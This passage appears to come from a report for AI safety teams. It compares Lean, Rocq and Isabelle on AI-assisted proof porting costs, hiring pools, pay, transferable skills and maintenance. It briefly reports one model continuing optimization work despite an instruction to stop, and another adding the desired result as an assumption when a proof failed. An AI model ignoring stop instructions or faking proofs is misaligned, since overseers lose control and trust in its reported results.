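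Two other models had one run each per system. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash cut the running time of the small programs by 5.0% in Lean and 0.8% in Rocq, but in both runs it found records of earlier optimization work and continued despite an instruction to stop. Kimi K3.1 cut the running time by 2.3% and 0.6%, though its Rocq version did slightly better on the larger benchmarks. All three models did better in Lean on the small programs, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But they all worked on the same two codebases, so the results don't show whether the advantage comes from Lean itself or from this particular Lean project. Several runs per system on a few different projects would be much more informative.

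### Why the two studies disagree

A 5% success rate on library proofs is consistent with a complete port of CompCert because the two results measure different things. The library files in Wu and colleagues' benchmark contain 21 lemmas on average, and one error anywhere fails the whole file. A model that got each lemma right 87% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 5% of such files entirely right. An agent that can run Lean, however, keeps the lemmas that work and retries the rest.

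Feedback makes a large difference even without a big team of agents. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues let models revise their answers after seeing Rocq's error messages, and translated 478 of 488 competition statements. Experts checked 150 of these and found three errors. GPT-5.5, the best model in Wu and colleagues' test, is also older than the models that did the port.

The studies do agree that acceptance by the target system is weak evidence of a correct translation, as the 54% result and the 1,091 empty theorems show. They also agree that libraries account for much of the work. In the CompCert port, nearly 30% of the Lean code consists of general foundations and a floating-point library that the compiler needs.

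### Does the choice still matter?

Paulson argues that AI can easily translate readable, structured proofs, and that "you no longer need to worry about which one you choose." Wu and colleagues' data slightly support the point about readability. Averaged over the five models and three targets, 4.8% of proof translations from Isabelle succeeded, compared with 4.1% from HOL Light, 3.5% from Lean and 2.8% from Rocq. Isabelle's structured style may help a model follow the argument, but differences this small could have other causes.

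Moving a large project is not easy. The CompCert port from Rocq to Lean took six weeks, an expert and an enormous amount of computing, even though the two systems have similar logics. There seems to be no AI-written port of that size into or out of Isabelle. *Lean2Isabelle* first predicts the Isabelle statement and then writes a proof of it, which makes it easier to tell a wrong statement from a failed proof.

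Even a perfect port copies only one version of a project. When CompCert's developers fix a bug or add support for a processor in Rocq, someone has to make the same change in Lean. A team that depends on an active project in another system will have to keep porting changes or use an outdated copy. Iris-Lean, the port of the Iris framework, has already taken several years of work, mostly without AI.

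Paulson is right that the choice matters less than it used to. A team can start in the system its members know and expect to be able to switch later. But a port moves only the theorems, not the people, the review habits or later updates to the original, so a team that expects to build on someone else's work for years should still choose the system that work is in.

### What switching would cost a small team

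The CompCert port used 83.5 billion recorded tokens. About 78.0 billion were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and which providers usually bill at a discount. Another 5.2 billion were new input, and only 0.3 billion were output. At assumed prices per million tokens of $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output, the total would be about $74,000, or 50 cents per line of Rocq. The real bill could be higher, since about a quarter of the recorded sessions have no token counts.

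The estimates below use the same cost per line. The working times in the first two rows are guesses that assume the work is done by an expert in both systems.

| Project | Lines to move | Model use | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about agents, with its supporting lemmas | 5,000 | $2,500 | 1–2 weeks |
| A verified guard or monitor | 20,000 | $10,000 | 3–4 weeks |
| A system the size of CompCert | 149,000 | $74,000 | 6 weeks |

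For a small team, the expert's time will usually cost more than the model. The expert should spend most of that time comparing the new definitions and statements with the old ones. A team that doesn't know the new system well will need longer or have to pay an outside reviewer.

A proof's line count can understate the cost of moving it, because anything it relies on that the new system lacks must be moved too. A theorem about expected reward needs little besides the probability theory that Lean and Isabelle already have. But a 2,000-line proof about a sandbox on seL4 relies on seL4's own Isabelle proofs, which had 200,000 lines in 2009 and have grown since. Moving them to Lean would cost at least $100,000 at the same rate. It would be cheaper to leave the sandbox proof in Isabelle and write only the new guard in Lean, even with the manual check needed where the two proofs meet.

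## Whom can a safety team hire for each system?

A safety team will find the most candidates for Lean, although many of them are mathematicians or beginners. Rocq's community has more people who have verified software, and Isabelle's is small but includes some very experienced engineers. Technology companies want the same specialists and usually pay more than safety nonprofits. But much of the skill carries over between systems, so a team can also hire people who write good specifications and let them learn a new system on the job.

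### How many users each system has

The best figures for Rocq come from a survey in February 2022, when the system was still called Coq. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* (de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís et al., 2023) describes the survey as the largest so far of any proof assistant's users. The Lean figures below come from the Lean FRO, and the Isabelle figure comes from Eberl.

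| System | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Over 10,000 | September 2024 | Members of the community's Zulip chat |
| Lean | Over 100,000 | September 2025 | Installs of the editor extension |
| Lean | Over 50 | May 2025 | University-level courses taught with Lean |
| Rocq | 466 | February 2022 | People who answered the survey |
| Isabelle | 566 | 2025 | Authors in the Archive of Formal Proofs |

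These numbers can't be compared directly, and most are weak evidence of expertise. An install may belong to a student who tried Lean for one afternoon, and a chat account stays open after its owner loses interest. Stanford AI for Lean, a student group, had about 90 members on Discord in spring 2026, but only 12 to 15 people came to its weekly meetings. An author in the Archive of Formal Proofs has at least finished a development and had it accepted by an editor. The 566 authors are therefore better evidence of skill than 10,000 chat accounts, although some may have published a single entry as students and never used Isabelle again.

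Lean's user base has grown quickly, so a typical Lean candidate has probably used the system for only a few years. Lean's chat had 5,000 members in November 2021 and reached 10,000 within three years. In 2024, people installed the editor extension more than 30,000 times. By contrast, about 40% of the Rocq users in the survey analysis had more than five years' experience.

### What the people in each community can do

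Lean's best-known users are mathematicians. They can help a team state a theorem about expected reward and find the parts of Mathlib needed to prove it, but many have probably never specified a program that handles files or network requests.

Lean's software users are a newer group, and employers have begun to look for them on the Lean chat. In *Formal Verification Engineer at Reilabs*, Penciak (2025) asked for Lean users interested in program verification and cryptography. In *Consultants to work on Aeneas verification tool*, Ho (2026) sought consultants for Aeneas, which Microsoft uses to verify its cryptographic library. One goal of the project is for product engineers and proof engineers to verify code as fast as it goes into production. Someone with Aeneas experience would suit a safety team with a guard written in Rust.

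*Coq Community Survey 2022 Results* reports that Rocq's users are mainly computer scientists and that the other proof assistant they have used most is Agda, a dependently typed language. In de Almeida Borges and colleagues' analysis, about 67% of respondents used Rocq to verify software. Of all the respondents, 46% had a PhD, 54% worked in academia and 32% were students. The survey reached volunteers through Rocq's forums and is nearly five years old, so it can't show how many of these people have since moved to Lean.

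In the survey, respondents who had used Rocq for more than five years were about 17 percentage points more likely than those with two to five years to use a general library from outside the standard distribution, after adjusting for age, employment and other differences. They were also 32 points more likely to use continuous integration, which rechecks a project's proofs automatically whenever somebody changes it. These correlations may arise because people learn such habits slowly, or because people with small projects give up Rocq before their fifth year. Either way, a team that hires a recent graduate shouldn't assume that the new hire will set up automatic checks.

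Rocq users also don't all know the same libraries. Only 29% of the respondents in the analysis used SSReflect, the set of tactics in which much of Rocq's formal mathematics is written. A candidate who has verified compilers for years may have to learn SSReflect before contributing to a probability proof.

Isabelle's experts come largely from a few universities. In *An Isabelle Foundation?*, Paulson (2025) recalls that Munich and Cambridge steadily supplied students and postdocs, many of whom became key developers. Because the leaders of both groups had retired, he wanted another university to take on that role. Training continues elsewhere, but can be on a very small scale. In summer 2026, the *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* offered one fellow ten weeks with researchers at Sheffield, Copenhagen and King's College London, building AI tools for Isabelle.

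Experienced Isabelle users often already work in industry. The recipients of June Andronick's reply to Paulson included staff at Amazon and Apple as well as academics (Andronick 2025, *An Isabelle Foundation?*). Andronick works at Proofcraft, which was founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. The company sells verification services (seL4 Foundation, *Thank you Proofcraft, silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2026*), so a team that needs changes to an seL4 proof could hire it for a few months instead of recruiting an Isabelle expert.

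### What employers ask for and what they pay

Employers in 2025 and 2026 often wanted experience with formal methods and cared less about which proof assistant a candidate had used. In one ad for an applied scientist, Amazon required a PhD or equivalent research experience and some background in logic or verification. It listed Lean, Dafny, Isabelle and Rocq only among the preferred qualifications. Amazon's *Applied Scientist, AWS Automated Reasoning* (2026) sought someone in London who knew interactive theorem proving, programming-language semantics and generative AI. Jane Street, a trading firm that is setting up a verification team, says in its *Formal Methods Engineer* ad that there is no specific checklist.

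Even a company built on Lean will consider engineers who know other proof assistants. Harmonic (2026), which makes the Aristotle prover, advertised in August for an engineer to verify customers' hardware and software. Applicants needed practical experience with at least one proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Agda. Lean expertise was a plus, as was fluency in another system. The engineer would help customers decide which properties matter and write the specifications, while Aristotle did much of the proving.

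The Beneficial AI Foundation has advertised for a research scientist and an engineer. Helia (2026), in *AI Safety Research Scientist*, asks for significant experience in formal verification but names no proof assistant. The engineer described in the foundation's *Software Engineer* would improve Verus and build a tool that exports Verus's unproved statements to Lean. The table compares the foundation's pay with the pay in Amazon's *Applied Scientist, Agentic Automated Reasoning Group*, Harmonic's *Research Engineer, Technical Lead* and the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods*.

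| Employer | Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Software engineer | $70,000–150,000 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation (Helia) | Research scientist | $70,000–180,000 |
| Amazon | Applied scientist, Austin | $142,800–193,200 |
| Harmonic | Research engineer, technical lead | $225,000–450,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Head of formal methods funding | $300,000–370,000 |

The jobs differ in seniority, and Harmonic's technical lead also needs to know reinforcement learning. Still, the Beneficial AI Foundation's highest salary for a research scientist is $45,000 below Harmonic's lowest for its lead. The foundation's range is closer to Amazon's, and its top is well above the bottom of Amazon's. A safety nonprofit can therefore compete for some researchers on salary, particularly if it allows remote work as the foundation does, but it will struggle to outbid a start-up for a senior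 researcher.

### Whether Lean companies enlarge the pool

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that use Lean. Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November, according to Welcome to the Jungle. Hong (2025), in *Axiom Math*, told Lean users that Axiom had raised between $50 million and $100 million with only about ten people. She sought mathematicians who were Lean experts and offered "top-of-market cash and equity packages." In June 2026, Pramaana Labs announced $27 million for verification based on Lean. Alignerr, which supplies AI developers with training data, also recruits people to write Lean proofs.

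In the short run, these companies probably take more experts from safety teams than they create. It takes years to become good at designing definitions and large proofs, so the number of senior people can't grow as quickly as the funding. In 2025 the Mathlib Initiative was also hiring mathematicians to review Mathlib's backlog of proposed changes, and a start-up would want the same kind of people.

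Over several years, the companies may enlarge the pool of Lean candidates. Well-paid jobs give students a reason to take a Lean course, and some people trained at start-ups will later want to change employers. The supply of junior candidates should grow first, so a safety team with one experienced person who can supervise two juniors is better placed to benefit than a team looking for its first expert.

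More people and money don't necessarily mean more work on safety, though. Quinn Dougherty, who follows the use of formal methods in AI security, argues that investment in formal methods, and in Lean especially, will improve AI security only if people direct the new tools at problems such as confining an AI system. In late 2025, Dougherty expected investors to push most of the mathematics companies towards generating verified software during 2026. Harmonic's August ad fits that prediction, but the company's engineers will verify whatever its customers pay for, which may be a bank's payment system before a sandbox for AI agents.

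The OpenAI Foundation's ad for a head of formal methods suggests that a funder can deliberately direct money to this field. The person hired would award grants and contracts to strengthen critical software, the infrastructure of frontier AI and the constraints on AI-enabled systems. The foundation wants someone with at least five to ten years' experience, or the equivalent, who understands the gap between a successful proof and a system people can use. The program could help with the shortage if it funds training as well as projects, but otherwise it will add to the competition for the same people.

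### Which skills carry over

Yoichi Hirai used Rocq at work for years, verified smart contracts in Isabelle, and now develops Clean, a Lean framework for arithmetic circuits. These circuits express a computation as polynomial equations so that one computer can prove to another that it did the computation correctly. Hirai's *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits* (2025) covers seven frameworks in Lean, Rocq and ACL2, an older proof assistant.

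One small circuit tests whether a number *x* is zero. Its output, *z*, should be 1 if *x* is zero and 0 otherwise. The circuit has two equations, in which *y* is a helper value that whoever runs the computation may choose:

x · y = 1 − z

x · z = 0

If *x* is zero, the first equation becomes 0 = 1 − *z*, so *z* must be 1. If *x* isn't zero, the second equation gives *z* = 0, and *y* = 1/*x* then solves the first. Anyone who has found this argument can use it in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The name of the lemma about products that equal zero and the tactic that applies it differ between systems.

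Knowing what to specify also carries over between systems. A circuit needs one theorem that every solution of its equations gives the right output, and another that every correct computation has a solution. Hirai examined a Lean project that verifies processor instructions and found that its theorem for addition covered only the first, so equations with no solution would satisfy it. Someone who has learned to ask for the second theorem in Rocq will ask for it in Lean, and will also notice when a spending guard refuses everything.

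Syntax and library knowledge carry over much less well. Hirai had forgotten how to write hints in ACL2, so Claude Code supplied them. Hirai estimates that this made stating and proving theorems about 100 times faster. But when Claude was about to give up, Hirai could still suggest hints that would make the prover use lemmas it had already proved instead of expanding every definition.

Hirai was using Lean every day, yet the hardest obstacle arose there. Neither Hirai nor Claude could work out how to reason about the way the Lean framework zk-lean chains operations together. A candidate who knows the right library can therefore be more useful than one who knows only the right proof assistant. A team could test for this knowledge by asking applicants to make a small change in the library they would use.

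Metaprogramming, or writing new tactics and other extensions, is also specific to each system. According to Amazon Science, engineers wrote their own proof automation in Isabelle for the Nitro Isolation Engine. One of those engineers could reuse the idea behind a tactic in Lean, but would have to learn Lean's internals before rebuilding it. A team that plans to write much of its own automation needs at least one specialist in its chosen system.

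In a 2018 ad for proof engineers, Data61, then home to the seL4 team, required functional programming, logic, basic C and a willingness to learn quickly. Experience with Isabelle, HOL4 or Rocq was welcome but optional, and the team offered training on the job. That worked for a large group with many experts to learn from, but a two-person safety team has fewer people to ask. Shi, Torczon and colleagues watched 30 people do their everyday work in Rocq and Lean, and they warn in *QED in Context* that even experts find proof assistants challenging to use effectively. AI agents now fill in much of the syntax, which makes switching easier, but someone still has to judge what they write. Hirai, for example, noticed that Claude had added the desired result as an assumption when it couldn't prove that a circuit in Clean was correct.

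Nagashima's ProofStudio has the same ten examples in all three systems, which makes it convenient for testing candidates from different communities. One example is a sorting program. The interviewer could delete half of its specification, leaving only the requirement that the output be in order, and ask what is wrong. The deleted half requires the output to contain each element as many times as the input does. Without it, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. A candidate who spots this gap in an unfamiliar system is probably a better hire than one who knows every tactic but misses it.

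### When the first author leaves

Suppose the engineer who verified the spending guard leaves, and the product team then asks for refund support. The obvious change is to subtract each refund from the amount already spent. Every proof is easy to repair, because subtracting can't take the total above the limit. But subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so if an agent has spent 50 cents and gets 80 back, its recorded total is 0 and the other 30 cents go unrecorded. The new maintainer also has to know whether the limit applied to net spending or total purchases. If it applied to net spending, an agent can repeatedly buy and return things, moving far more than its limit through the account.

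In any proof assistant, readers can't tell from the code why a definition was chosen unless its author wrote the reason down. A team should therefore have a second person review the definitions while their author is still around. The reviewer must read the language well enough to object to a theorem, but doesn't have to be able to write the proofs.

Lean makes it easiest to find such a reader and to replace the author. But the replacement will have to do the monthly upgrades, and may face a backlog if nobody has done them since the author left. An AI agent can speed up the proof repairs. When a change to a table broke proofs in an ACL2 project, Claude was fixing them before Hirai understood why they had broken.

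Isabelle's public archive handles much of that routine work, but the safety team is still responsible for what its definitions mean. Only about 15 people actively maintain the libraries that come with Isabelle. If the code has to stay private, the team can't use the archive and will need to find both a maintainer and a reviewer in the smallest of the three communities.

The first thing to check in a Rocq project is whether it has continuous integration. Only 31% of respondents in de Almeida Borges and colleagues' analysis used it on any project. Without it, a new maintainer may not learn that a library has changed until a proof fails months later, after the person who could have explained it has left.

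Projects in all three systems also need a record of which versions worked. Hirai got a Rocq framework running in about 20 minutes, including sending its developers a small correction to the build instructions. The Lean project on processor instructions took nearly two hours to build. Its announcement didn't include the code version, so Hirai had to guess, and the most likely version lacked a finished proof for one instruction. Hirai couldn't check whether the formal model in an ACL2 project matched the Rust code because a dependency wasn't recorded. A departing author can prevent most of these problems in an afternoon by writing down the versions and having a colleague rebuild everything on a clean machine.
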